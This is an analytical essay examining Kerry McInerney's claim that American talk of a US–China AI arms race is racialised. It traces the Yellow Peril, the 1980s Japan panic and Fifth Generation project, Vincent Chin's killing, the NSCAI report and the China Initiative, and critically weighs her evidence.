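# The "Yellow Techno-Peril" argument: race and racism in talk of a US–China AI arms race

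## Western fears of Asian power and technology before the AI race

People who speak of an "AI arms race" describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between states, above all the United States and China, that one side must win. In 2024 Kerry McInerney, a researcher in AI ethics, argued in the journal *Big Data & Society* that American talk of this race is racialised. She says it presents the two countries as opposed civilisations and revives an old fear that China will overrun or control the West. She calls the new form of this fear the "Yellow Techno-Peril". Much of her case is that the new fear continues older ones, so it depends on what those older fears were and whom they affected.

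### The Yellow Peril

Racialisation is the process by which people come to understand a group, or a dispute with it, through race. A dispute over wages or trade becomes racial when one side attributes the other's conduct to ancestry, or holds everyone of that ancestry responsible for it.

The Yellow Peril is the racist idea, dating from the nineteenth century, that East Asian peoples threaten to overrun or dominate the West. The phrase's origin is uncertain. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Yellow Perils*, an online collection of images with commentary, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany seems to have used it first. The historian Thoralf Klein, in *The Yellow Peril*, thinks that Europeans adapted it from North America in the 1890s. Klein links the growth of the fear to three wars that became media events in Europe: Japan's war with China in 1894–95, the Boxer War in China in 1900–01 and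 Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05.

Kaiser Wilhelm II did a good deal to spread the idea of a Yellow Peril. In 1895, after Japan had defeated China, he sketched a picture, and his former painting teacher, Hermann Knackfuss, produced the final version. In it, the archangel Michael stands on a bluff with female warriors, who represent the Christian nations of Europe, and points to a Buddha ringed with flame on the horizon. The picture makes no explicit political reference to a Yellow Peril, according to EGO's encyclopedia entry on it, *Völker Europas wahret Eure heiligsten Güter*. Wilhelm made the connection himself when he gave copies to the ships carrying troops to suppress the Boxers, who had risen against foreigners in China.

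A Japanese victory prompted the picture, but the Kaiser used it against the Chinese. Such shifts between Japan and China were typical, and artists who disagreed about which country was the danger still portrayed it as yellow. MIT Visualizing Cultures reproduces a pair of postcards of the Russo-Japanese War by the artist T. Bianco. The first shows Europe's leaders asleep while a yellow crowd pours out of China, and in the second the Japanese emperor has taken command of the crowd. Another artist instead showed Japan guarding Europe against China.

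American hostility to Chinese immigrants had led to laws well before the Kaiser's picture. In the 1870s white workers in California accused Chinese labourers of taking their jobs, and in 1882 Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. Congress extended the ban in 1892 and 1902 and did not repeal it until 1943. An essay from the Asian American Writers' Workshop, a literary organisation, traces Congress's exclusive power over immigration to the 1880s, when politicians also presented Chinese immigrants as a threat to national security.

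In 1971, Webster's New International Dictionary still gave two senses of "Yellow Peril": a danger to Western civilisation from the growing power of "Oriental" peoples, and a danger to Western living standards from immigrants who would work for very low wages. *The Yellow Peril in American Film and Visual Culture* (Chong, 2015) finds that American usage likewise covered both wars in Asia and Asian immigration. This habit of treating a government, a culture and a diaspora as one thing matters more to McInerney's argument than the lurid imagery does. People who believed in the Yellow Peril counted a Chinese laundryman in San Francisco as part of it, even though he had no say in what Beijing or Tokyo did.

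In *The Yellow Peril Discourse in Anglophone and Sinophone Literatures and Cultures*, Shi (2021) criticizes English-language scholars for letting "Yellow Peril" become a fixed concept, when its uses varied considerably between places and periods. A resemblance between a 1905 postcard and a 2019 think-tank article is a reason to look for a connection, but does not establish one.

### Techno-Orientalism and the Japan panic

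The postcard artists drew Asia as savage and numerous. Fear of an Asia that was technologically ahead of the West is harder to explain, and the usual explanation starts from Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978). Said, a Palestinian American literary scholar, argued that Western writers had described "the East" as backward, passive and feminine, and so defined the West as modern, active and masculine. He thought these descriptions reflected the West's view of itself more than any real place.

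Japan's economic success did not fit this contrast between a modern West and a backward East, because an Eastern country was now building better cars than Detroit. David Morley and Kevin Robins called the Western reaction "techno-orientalism", first in an article, Morley and Robins (1992), *Techno-orientalism*, and then in a 1995 book. As Morley later summarised the argument, the panic over Japan and the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore has to be understood in light of the weakening of the old assumption that to be modern was to be Western. Morley and Robins described fascination as well as fear. "Japan is the future", they wrote, and it seemed to them that this future was displacing the Western one.

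Roh, Huang and Niu (2015), in *Technologizing Orientalism*, use the term more widely, for any imagining of Asia and Asians in "hypo- or hypertechnological terms", in fiction or politics. Their early example is Dr. Fu Manchu, the villain of Sax Rohmer's stories from 1912 onwards. He commands all the resources of science in one part of the serial, but in another he has to kidnap European engineers because China has none. They also find that Western writers portrayed Japan as an inventor and China, from the 1990s, as a factory of interchangeable workers. Talk of China as a rival in AI is closer to the older picture of Japan.

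This definition is so broad that a critic needs a further test to tell prejudice from an accurate report about who makes good chips. If portrayals of Asians as technically backward and portrayals of them as technically superior both qualify, then so do most portrayals of Asian technology.

Frey (2020), in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, recalls a 1988 meeting of American computer scientists to assess Japan's new machines, after which, a *New York Times* reporter wrote, "any illusions that America had maintained its wide lead evaporated." American alarm about Japan went well beyond computers. The historian M. J. Heale, in *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), dates the revival of Yellow Peril fears in American politics to roughly 1980–1993. Shortly after Ronald Reagan left office in 1989, a poll found that Americans now saw Japan, rather than the Soviet Union, as the greatest threat. Japan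 was then a democracy and a military ally that hosted American bases. Heale allows that economic anxiety contributed to the scare, but he emphasizes Reagan's economic policies, party politics, a media war and the end of the Cold War. He also records that the scare had many critics at the time.

Some speakers used more racial language than others. Lee Iacocca, the head of Chrysler, used the language of war but directed it at a country, writing in his 1984 autobiography that the United States was in "another major war with Japan", this one over trade. *Camera Men* (2017), a study of the period's fiction, reproduces the passage. John Dingell, a congressman from Michigan, targeted a race when he blamed the car industry's troubles on "little yellow men".

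### Japan's Fifth Generation project

AI was part of the panic. In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, Garvey (2020) argues that the first AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian economy was with Japan, before the present rivalry with China. He says it began in 1981, when Japan announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, and lasted more than a decade.

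Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the project with industry in 1982. *The Japanese Create a Stir* (Nilsson, 2013) summarises the goal as machines that could draw inferences from large stores of data and knowledge and converse with people in ordinary language. The planners intended to build the hardware and software together, in three phases over ten years, with a budget of $500 million. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) adds a more domestic aim, which was to fix how badly computers of the time handled written Japanese.

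Part of the plan drew on American work. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had promoted "expert systems", programs that encode what a specialist, such as a doctor or a chemist, knows about one narrow field. The Japanese planners consulted him, and in 1981 he praised the project in an invited address in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat the project posed.

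In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming a more important source of wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so they thought it had no choice but to seek dominance in computing and build a knowledge industry. They concluded that Japan's national AI programme was a bid to become the world's leading industrial power, and warned that if it succeeded, the United States would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large American project in response, which they described as essential to national defence.

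Garvey thinks the threat was empty and that the people warning of it wanted funding. The Pentagon's research agency, later known as DARPA, had cut AI funding in the early 1970s after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Officials who would no longer fund AI for its promise might still fund it out of fear that Japan would succeed. Garvey also points out that the Japanese project was basic research, with no plans for commercial products.

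Others read Japan's intentions differently. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes the project as the ministry's effort to overtake the American computer industry. Gaines, a computer scientist writing while it was under way, saw a commercial reason for it, since Japan needed a consumer market for mass-produced chips. In a draft review of the book, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described the project as an attempt to break out of "the habit of copying" and contribute Japan's own share of science (JMC 1983, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*). It seems that Japan did want to compete, and that Feigenbaum and McCorduck exaggerated an ambitious research plan into a bid for economic supremacy.

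The warning led American companies and Western governments to fund computing programmes of their own. Thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* called the "most direct business counter" to Japan. DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme with a budget of about $1 billion. Its backers used fear of the Japanese project to lobby Congress for the money, as the independent writer Gwern notes in a review of a history of the programme. Europe followed with a $1.5 billion programme and Britain with a $500 million one. Japan's original budget was among the smallest of the four, but each government could now cite the others' spending.

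Neither side got the results it had paid for. Enthusiasm for expert systems collapsed towards the end of the 1980s, when companies found that the products did not perform as advertised. Japan's economy slumped soon afterwards, and American computer scientists wrote the Fifth Generation off as a failure; many claimed they had never taken it seriously. Garvey's complaint that nobody judged the Western programmes by the same standard is too strong, at least today. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a billion-dollar Pentagon programme that over-promised, under-delivered and faded into "embarrassed obscurity" in the early 1990s, a description that fits Strategic Computing.

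The episode is more ambiguous as evidence about race than as evidence about exaggeration. Feigenbaum and McCorduck made an economic argument that could apply to any resource-poor country with a strong electronics industry. But their readers were already hearing about Japan in the terms that Iacocca and Dingell used, and Garvey argues that this made the book's case for funding more persuasive.

### The killing of Vincent Chin

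The period's best-known act of violence against an Asian American stemmed from the car industry's troubles, not from computing. On 19 June 1982, in the Detroit area, Ronald Ebens and his stepson Michael Nitz beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, with a baseball bat. Chin died four days later. The two men pleaded to manslaughter, and the judge gave each of them a $3,000 fine, $780 in costs and three years' probation, but no prison time. Becky Little, in an article for History.com, quotes the judge as saying, "These aren't the kind of men you send to jail." Kin Yee, who headed the Detroit Chinese Welfare Council, called the punishment "a license to kill for $3,000".

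After protests, the federal government prosecuted Ebens and Nitz in what CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, describes as the first federal civil rights trial involving an Asian American. In 1984 the court convicted Ebens on one count and sentenced him to 25 years, but acquitted Nitz. According to EBSCO's *Vincent Chin murder*, an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1986. A second jury acquitted Ebens the following year.

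The link to Japan rests largely on a witness who reported hearing "It's because of you [obscenity] ... we're out of work", according to Wikipedia's *Murder of Vincent Chin*. Both men denied a racial motive, as the Zinn Education Project notes, and no criminal verdict establishing such a motive survived. When the judge defended his sentence, he described a man who had held a responsible job for 17 or 18 years and a son who was also employed, which does not match the common description of the attackers as two laid-off autoworkers. If the witness heard correctly, an American of Chinese descent died in Detroit because of anger at Japanese cars, the same confusion seen in the 1905 postcards. Many Asian Americans understood the killing that way, and the case did much to form a shared Asian American political identity.

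### From civilisations to an "AI arms race"

In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Japan's boom had ended, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a general theory of what would follow the Cold War. His *Foreign Affairs* article "The Clash of Civilizations?" argued that culture would replace ideology or economics as the main source of conflict. States would remain the strongest actors, but the principal conflicts would be between nations from different civilisations. He defined a civilisation as the broadest cultural identity people have, short of being human. Huntington reasoned that people can change sides in a conflict of ideologies but not in a conflict of civilisations, where the question is "What are you?"

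Samuel Huntington did not think clashes between civilisations were inevitable, but he thought they would tend to be more violent and harder to settle than other conflicts. He concluded that civilisations would have to learn to coexist. He also classed Japan as a separate civilisation from the "Confucian" one centred on China, so his scheme does not simply repeat the Yellow Peril, whose believers grouped the two countries together.

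Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Said objected that Huntington treated civilisations as sealed units, each with a single character, and ignored the arguments within them and the centuries of borrowing between them. This objection bears particularly on the question "What are you?" If Chinese people disagree about what China is, as people everywhere disagree about their own countries, then an observer can infer little about anyone's loyalties from their descent. The objection does not settle whether Huntington's forecast was good, since someone could reject his categories and still expect the United States and China to come into conflict over power or trade.

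AI became part of that rivalry in the following decade. In March 2016 a Google program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. More than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Although Garvey scorned the scare over Japan, he wrote in 2018 that the threat from China "may have some substance behind it", and he described the plan as one for "world domination in AI". The plan set a more limited, though still ambitious, goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation.

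American use of the phrase "AI arms race" grew quickly in these years. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding (2018), in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, reported that a Google search for it returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018. This count is a crude measure of how quickly the idea became common, because it includes critics of the phrase, these three among them, as well as believers. It also does not show whether race plays a part in the phrase's use. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commissioners concluded in their 2021 final report that the United States "must win the AI competition", and that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans".

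## McInerney's argument, 2021 to 2024

McInerney first set out her argument in a short essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. She published it in 2021 under the name Kerry Mackereth. The essay treated the Commission's final report, which had just come out, as a prime example of "AI nationalism", a term the investor Ian Hogarth coined for politics that ties a country's standing in the world to its progress in AI.

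McInerney argued that the AI race is a contest over racial and civilisational superiority as well as technology. She drew on Michael Adas, who found that by the mid-nineteenth century Europeans judged how developed a society was by its machines and mathematics. She thought AI fits this history closely because people had also long used the idea of intelligence to rank races and sexes. She took from Huntington the idea of a conflict over what people are, and claimed that those who see the rivalry this way treat China's "mere existence" as a threat. She traced the emotional force of such talk to the Yellow Peril and to a related picture of Asian workers as machines, suited to dull and repetitive labour.

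McInerney said at the outset that she did not mean to defend the Chinese state's AI policies, and cited its persecution of the Uyghurs. Among other closing questions, she asked how critics could condemn such policies without treating a state, a people and a civilisation as one thing. The essay has little evidence about AI itself. Its quotations from American officials come from the Commission and a 2017 Pentagon report.

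Other critics had already attacked the idea of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that a "winner takes all" mentality could lead developers to neglect safety and governments to distrust each other. They thought it might even lead to attacks, such as cyberattacks or the targeting of a rival's AI staff. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl pointed out in 2022 that the United States built up its nuclear arsenal partly because it wrongly believed that first the Nazis and then the Soviets were ahead. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now argued in 2023 that technology companies use talk of a race to resist regulation.

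McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, accepts these warnings but finds that such critics "engage only sparingly" with race. This is largely true, although in 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues had argued that claims about Eastern and Western values often lack evidence and hinder cooperation on AI. They wrote about culture, and McInerney added a connection between such claims and the history of anti-Asian racism.

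### How she gathered and read her material

In 2022 and 2023, as a research fellow for AI Now, McInerney set up daily Google alerts for eight phrases. One was "AI arms race". The others each combined China and the US with a topic: antitrust, big tech, competition in technology, competition in AI, privacy in AI, "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She skimmed the headlines and added relevant articles, focusing on American media, to the database for AI Now's timeline of arms race rhetoric.

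She then analysed the material qualitatively, using a form of critical discourse analysis. This method involves reading texts closely for the assumptions and power relations in them, usually without counting how common these are. Following the feminist scholars Iris Marion Young and Michelle Lazar, she treats race as a set of power structures and shared feelings that shape what people regard as political. Her argument therefore does not depend on whether any particular general or executive is racist.

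McInerney leaves out how people in China and other Asian countries make, use and depict AI, and she does not trace in detail how talk of an arms race affects Chinese politics. These limits are reasonable for an article about American rhetoric, but they mean she cannot judge whether a particular warning about China is accurate. A warning's accuracy does not depend on whether its language is racist.

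### A contest of civilisations

In the first half of the argument, McInerney says that American speakers attribute China's conduct to an ancient culture when they could attribute it to politics. They then present the two cultures as opposites and the contest as one that only one side can win, sometimes as a struggle for survival. This turns a dispute between governments into a dispute between kinds of people, and makes cooperation seem unlikely or impossible.

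Her best example of this is *Understanding China's Confucian Edge in the Global AI Race*, a 2019 Quillette article by Craig Smith, a journalist whom she identifies as a correspondent for the Commission. Smith suggested that China's advantage in AI might go back to Confucius. He said Confucian thought discouraged individualism and so let the government use personal data freely. Chinese people may grumble about controls, he wrote, but "they accept those controls with a docility that surprises Western observers".

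McInerney's quotation stops just before Smith says that people still debate how much of this comes from culture older than communism and how much from "sheer repression". Elsewhere in the article he gives more ordinary reasons for China's lead, including a huge population, large numbers of engineers and a well-funded national plan. So he was less sure of the cultural explanation than he appears in her article. This does little to excuse the passage, because docility is an old stereotype of Asians. Smith also goes on to say that nearly everyone in China accepts surveillance, apart from "a thin veneer of Western-facing intellectuals", and ends by imagining how pleased Confucius would be.

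Lieutenant General Richard Moore, then a deputy chief of staff of the US Air Force, gave an almost equally good example in July 2023 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), he was answering a question about autonomous warfare. "Our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass," he said, adding that not everybody has one. He was plainly claiming that one civilisation is more moral than others.

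It is less clear whether Moore meant China. He named no country, and Hudson Institute's description of the event, *Sharpening the Air Force's Cyber and Spectrum Edge* (2023), lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats. Russia has been largely Christian for centuries, so religion does not neatly divide the United States from its rivals. Moore later told the *Washington Post* that insisting on AI in line with one's values "may not be unique to our society", though he did not expect any potential adversary to do so. But Mark Metcalf, a retired naval officer who has studied the Chinese military's public statements on AI, told the newspaper that the Chinese military is wary of handing weapons to algorithms because the Party could lose control of them.

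McInerney describes the contest as one between "the Judeo-Christian US and Confucian China", but none of the speakers she quotes draws that contrast. She combined it from remarks that Smith and Moore made four years apart. Smith did not mention Judaism or Christianity, and Moore did not mention Confucius or China.

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the Commission, is a weaker example. McInerney quotes him as saying in 2021 that AI "should be done with American Values", and he gave opposition to discrimination as an example. She finds this ironic given slavery and the killing of indigenous peoples. That is a fair criticism of his history, but a principle isn't racial just because a country fails to live up to it. Defense One (2021) reported that the commissioners also spoke of "American values" when they presented their report, which has a chapter calling for more oversight of the American government's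 own use of AI.

Schmidt made a remark in January 2022 that would have been better evidence for McInerney's argument. In an interview with GZERO Media (2022) about the apps that children use, he said that parents would not want "algorithms that are inspired by the Chinese and not by Western values". He was contrasting a people with a civilisation. Yet by GZERO's account he also blamed the ruling Communist Party for shaping the internet to its priorities. He seems to have moved between the Party and "the Chinese" without noticing, which is close to the habit McInerney describes.

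Several of her other quotations show only that the speaker thinks one side must win. Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warned in 2019 that the most innovative countries tend to dominate international relations. Will Roper, then in charge of buying weapons for the Air Force, wrote in 2020 of a digital "space race". Both men borrowed their comparisons from the Cold War. Americans talked about the Soviet Union in much the same way, so such language is poor evidence that race is involved.

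McInerney also objects to biological metaphors, because they can echo the old racist idea that peoples compete for survival as species do. One of her examples is Kempe's remark that the Soviet satellite Sputnik awoke America's "animal spirits". Economists since Keynes have used that phrase for the urge to invest and take risks, and Kempe applied it to Americans.

McInerney's main example does not support her argument. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, opens with the sentence "There is no AI arms race." Scharre uses a definition under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 per cent. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget, and concludes that AI does not meet that definition.

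Scharre makes one exception, for the speed of fighting. If one military automates its decisions to react faster, its rival has to do the same. Battles may end up moving too fast for anyone to control, with neither side gaining an advantage. Scharre compares this to what biologists call an arms race, "an unstable runaway escalation" of adaptations. Biologists use the term for predators and prey and also for males of the same species competing for females, so it does not imply that the rivals differ in kind. Scharre names no race and treats the two sides alike. He notes that some Chinese scholars foresee a battlefield "singularity", while American ones call the same prospect "hyperwar".

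McInerney correctly cites this article earlier as a critique of the arms race idea. She could reply that a biological metaphor may encourage racist thinking whatever its author intended, but she has no evidence of its effect on readers.

### The Commission's "values competition"

McInerney relies on the Commission in both the essay and the article. It was the only one of her examples that Congress had set up to advise on AI, so her case would be much stronger if its report treated Chinese people as the threat.

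The two phrases she quotes most come from the report's covering letter. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work call the AI competition "a values competition", and the values they discuss are liberty, privacy and democracy. They write that China's use of AI at home is a chilling precedent for "anyone around the world who cherishes individual liberty", which can include people in China. They also worry that technology can feed extremism in the United States. They do not mention ancestry, religion or Confucius.

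The commissioners come closest to answering McInerney directly in a later chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. They praise the work of China's AI researchers and describe the global reach of its companies and investors. They say this would not worry them on national security grounds if China were not "led by a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests", which is an objection to its government. They also propose a regular high-level dialogue with China on AI and other technologies, with joint work on climate change and disaster relief, and they advise against ending all joint research. McInerney argues that talk of a civilisational contest rules out cooperation, but the commissioners wanted both to win the competition and to cooperate.

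The commissioners make a similar distinction about spying. In NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, they accuse the Chinese Communist Party of a campaign to acquire American technology by legal and illegal means, but say the United States can counter it without cutting most research ties. They want the country to keep welcoming China's best doctoral students, 85 to 90 per cent of whom stay after they graduate. In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), they propose a special visa review for graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions affiliated with the military or intelligence services of certain countries. A Chinese student without such ties would not be subject to it.

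The commissioners separate the Chinese people from their government when they explain their reasons, but they are less careful in their choice of words. They present the visa review as an update to a 2020 presidential proclamation that applied only to Chinese nationals. They also warn that visitors from Chinese military institutions often hide their affiliations, which gives officials a reason to suspect any Chinese applicant. And they often write "China" when they mean the Party or the government, as when they complain that "China" is using American taxpayers' money to modernise its military.

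McInerney treats racism as a structure, so she could accept all this and still ask who ends up under suspicion, which a close reading of the report cannot show.

### From Japan to China, and from the state to its people

The second half of the argument is about the Yellow Techno-Peril. McInerney says that Americans' fear of an Eastern country overtaking the United States in technology, which they had about Japan in the 1980s, shifted to China after Japan's economy faltered. She thinks the fear is now stronger because China is a military rival, whereas Japan was an ally.

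The comparison with Japan is the best reason to think that American fear of China involves more than politics. Many Americans today would say that they fear China because it is a dictatorship with a large army, but Americans once feared Japan too, although it was a democratic ally. Japan was also a serious commercial competitor, however, and any country that seemed about to overtake the United States might alarm Americans. A comparison with West Germany, another ally with strong export industries, would help test this, but McInerney does not make one.

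She also argues that the rhetoric treats Chinese people, including Chinese Americans, as extensions of the Chinese state. Her historical example is the killing of Vincent Chin. Her recent ones include the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage, and the Secure Campus Act, a failed bill to keep Chinese nationals out of graduate science courses. She quotes Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who in 2018 called China a "whole-of-society" threat, and Donald Trump, who said that "almost every student" who comes from China is a spy.

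Trump's remark confuses the Chinese people with their government, as McInerney says. Wray's is more ambiguous, since he could have meant that the Chinese state makes use of many parts of society. Neither remark, as she quotes it, mentions AI. Her clearest evidence of this confusion among Americans therefore comes from talk about spies, while her evidence about AI mostly concerns countries and cultures. Talk about spies and talk about AI may well be connected, since AI is one of the technologies that officials fear spies will steal, but McInerney mostly assumes the connection.

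### What her sample can show

Smith's article and Moore's speech are enough to show that influential Americans have talked about AI as a contest of civilisations, and they are evidence against the claim that the rhetoric is never racialised.

McInerney sometimes claims more than this, writing that media coverage "increasingly" presents the race as a contest between civilisations and calling this a "trend". To show a trend she would need counts from at least two periods, and she gives none. Nor does she say how many articles the alerts produced, how many she judged relevant or how many of those contained no racial language. Most of her main examples about AI are also older than the alerts. Smith and Kempe wrote in 2019, Roper in 2020, and Scharre and the Commission in 2021. Of the examples discussed above, only Moore's speech dates from the two years when she collected her data, and she does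 not explain how she chose the others.

She has no comparison group either. Seven of her eight search phrases pair China with the United States, so they would turn up little about how Americans discuss Russian AI or competition from Europe. Two researchers could separately mark every mention of ancestry, heritage or national character in matched samples of articles on China and Russia. McInerney's case would be far stronger if such language were much more common in the articles on China. If it were about equally common, she would have found a way of talking about rivals in general.

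The article also cannot show that racial fear drives policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a different explanation. Citing *WIRED*, it traces the main work behind American export controls to a few people who had moved between a Washington research centre and the White House. It reports that after the release of ChatGPT, senior officials worried more about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Many in Washington came to believe that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. A person could believe this about any rival, though racial fear might make the belief more persuasive when the rival is China, as Garvey argued about Japan. McInerney has no evidence that would settle whether it does.

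### Her recommendations

McInerney's practical advice is more modest than her theory, and most of it does not depend on the disputed evidence. She asks journalists, officials and researchers to consider whether "arms race" is an accurate or useful term. She mentions Britain's invitation to China to its AI safety summit and China's Global AI Governance Initiative as signs that cooperation is possible.

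She also asks them not to present the two countries as irreconcilable civilisations, and not to confuse Chinese people with the Chinese government. She writes that it is "important and necessary" to criticise other countries' AI policies, especially where there are large-scale abuses such as the Chinese government's violence against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. She says critics should explain these policies by political and economic incentives and by racial ideologies within China, not by an inherent culture. This standard rules out Smith's appeal to Confucius but allows the Commission's objection to a "single-party authoritarian regime", although McInerney uses the Commission's report as a leading example of the problem.

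Finally, she recommends more research on race in the geopolitics of AI, and calls her article only a first step. She is working on a book on anti-Asian racism and AI, tentatively titled *Yellow Techno-Peril*, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*.

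## What threat talk does to people of Chinese descent, 2018 to 2026

McInerney's main recent example of Americans confusing Chinese people with the Chinese state is the China Initiative. The Justice Department ran this programme from November 2018 to February 2022, although her article once gives the end date as 2023. The department publicly explained why it started and ended the programme, so readers can compare its stated reasons with what its prosecutors did.

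### The China Initiative

The China Initiative's stated purpose was to stop the theft of American trade secrets. In the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session's China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018), Sessions said that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and set ten goals. Most concerned companies, foreign investment, unregistered lobbying or telecommunications equipment, but one was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning people such as university researchers whom China was co-opting to pass on technology.

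That goal came to dominate the programme, which from 2019 largely targeted academic researchers, MIT Technology Review reported in 2021. Law360's *'Overheated'* counted nearly two dozen indicted academics. Prosecutors had accused the overwhelming majority of them of making errors on government paperwork or false statements to investigators. Typically, they said a scientist had concealed ties to China when applying for a federal grant. Zhao (2026), in *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans*, points out that the disclosure rules were unclear at the time and that the government and universities had previously encouraged work with Chinese colleagues.

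The FBI's caseload also seemed to grow quickly. In February 2020 its director, Christopher Wray, spoke of about a thousand investigations into attempted theft of technology, and that June he spoke of more than 2,000 investigations of any kind that led back to the Chinese government. Lewis, in *Criminalizing China*, calls this a marked increase, but some of it may come from the broader definition.

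MIT Technology Review also did its own count of the programme's cases and found that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the programme targeted people who helped the Chinese government, which makes a particular effort to recruit scientists of Chinese descent. Even a fair programme would have charged many people of Chinese descent, though nobody knows how many.

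The rise in such prosecutions also began well before 2018. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an analysis of charges under the Economic Espionage Act, classified defendants by their names. Chinese defendants made up 17 per cent of the total from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards, while the share of other Asians stayed at 9 per cent. These percentages don't show whether Chinese espionage had grown or officials had become more suspicious of Chinese people. Talk of an AI race is unlikely to have started the trend, because the phrase was still rare before 2016.

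The outcomes of the cases are more informative. If prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against Chinese defendants, more of those cases should have failed, and many did. Law360 found more dismissals than convictions. Zhao reports that after three years, 40 of the 148 people charged had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many of the other 108 still faced charges, including some people in China whom American courts were unlikely to try.

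The best-known failure was the case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an American citizen for more than two decades. In January 2021 prosecutors charged him with grant fraud and false statements, and according to Zhao, the US attorney claimed that his loyalty was to China. Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* reports that a year later the government dropped the charges and admitted it could no longer meet its burden of proof. By then MIT had kept him off campus for the year and his laboratory had broken up. In the trial of Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, agents acknowledged they had used false information to justify watching him and his teenage son for two years. The court acquitted Hu.

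The US attorney's remark about Chen is the best support for McInerney's argument in the episode. The attorney read a missing line on a grant form as disloyalty in a man who had been an American for twenty years. The omission alone doesn't show disloyalty, so to read it that way one has to assume that Chen started out loyal to China.

In the speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022), then head of the department's National Security Division, announced the end of the programme. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, and he did not admit to discrimination. But he said that grouping cases under the name of one country had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, or saw people with ties to China differently. He also said that scientists had complained of a chilling effect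 on research.

Besides changing the name, Matthew Olsen said his division would now supervise academic cases and check the evidence of intent, how important the omission was, and any connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face criminal charges. The added checks suggest that he doubted the earlier cases were sound.

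The programme probably frightened many more people than it charged. In a 2021 survey by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, 50.7 per cent of ethnically Chinese scientists reported considerable fear or anxiety that the government was watching them. Zhao also cites a study which found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and that departures sped up after 2018. The pandemic and generous Chinese salaries must account for some of the increase.

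House Republicans brought forward a bill to revive the programme in September 2024. In July 2025 about a thousand academics, including six Nobel laureates, wrote to oppose another attempt to revive it through a spending bill.

### Students and researchers since then

The Secure Campus Act, a failed bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2020, went further than the China Initiative. It would have denied Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and technology, whether or not they had ties to the Chinese military.

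The second Trump administration adopted part of the idea. In mid-2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese nationals studying sensitive technical subjects. According to The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage*, the government was particularly interested in students with perceived links to the Chinese Communist Party. About 100 million people belong to the Party, so officials could find such a link for many students.

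Zhao writes that intrusive investigations of researchers have "continued apace" under this administration, but the report he cites on scientists' complaints dates from 2023, when Joe Biden was president. The Diplomat cites a more recent *Wall Street Journal* report, from May 2025, that Chinese scientists in the United States were facing more scrutiny and some had lost jobs or visas.

Fewer Chinese students are now getting visas. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, reports 40,034 visas for Chinese nationals, 34 per cent below the 2024 total. Visas for Indians also fell steeply, and few people describe India as the enemy in an AI race. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from a general tightening of immigration.

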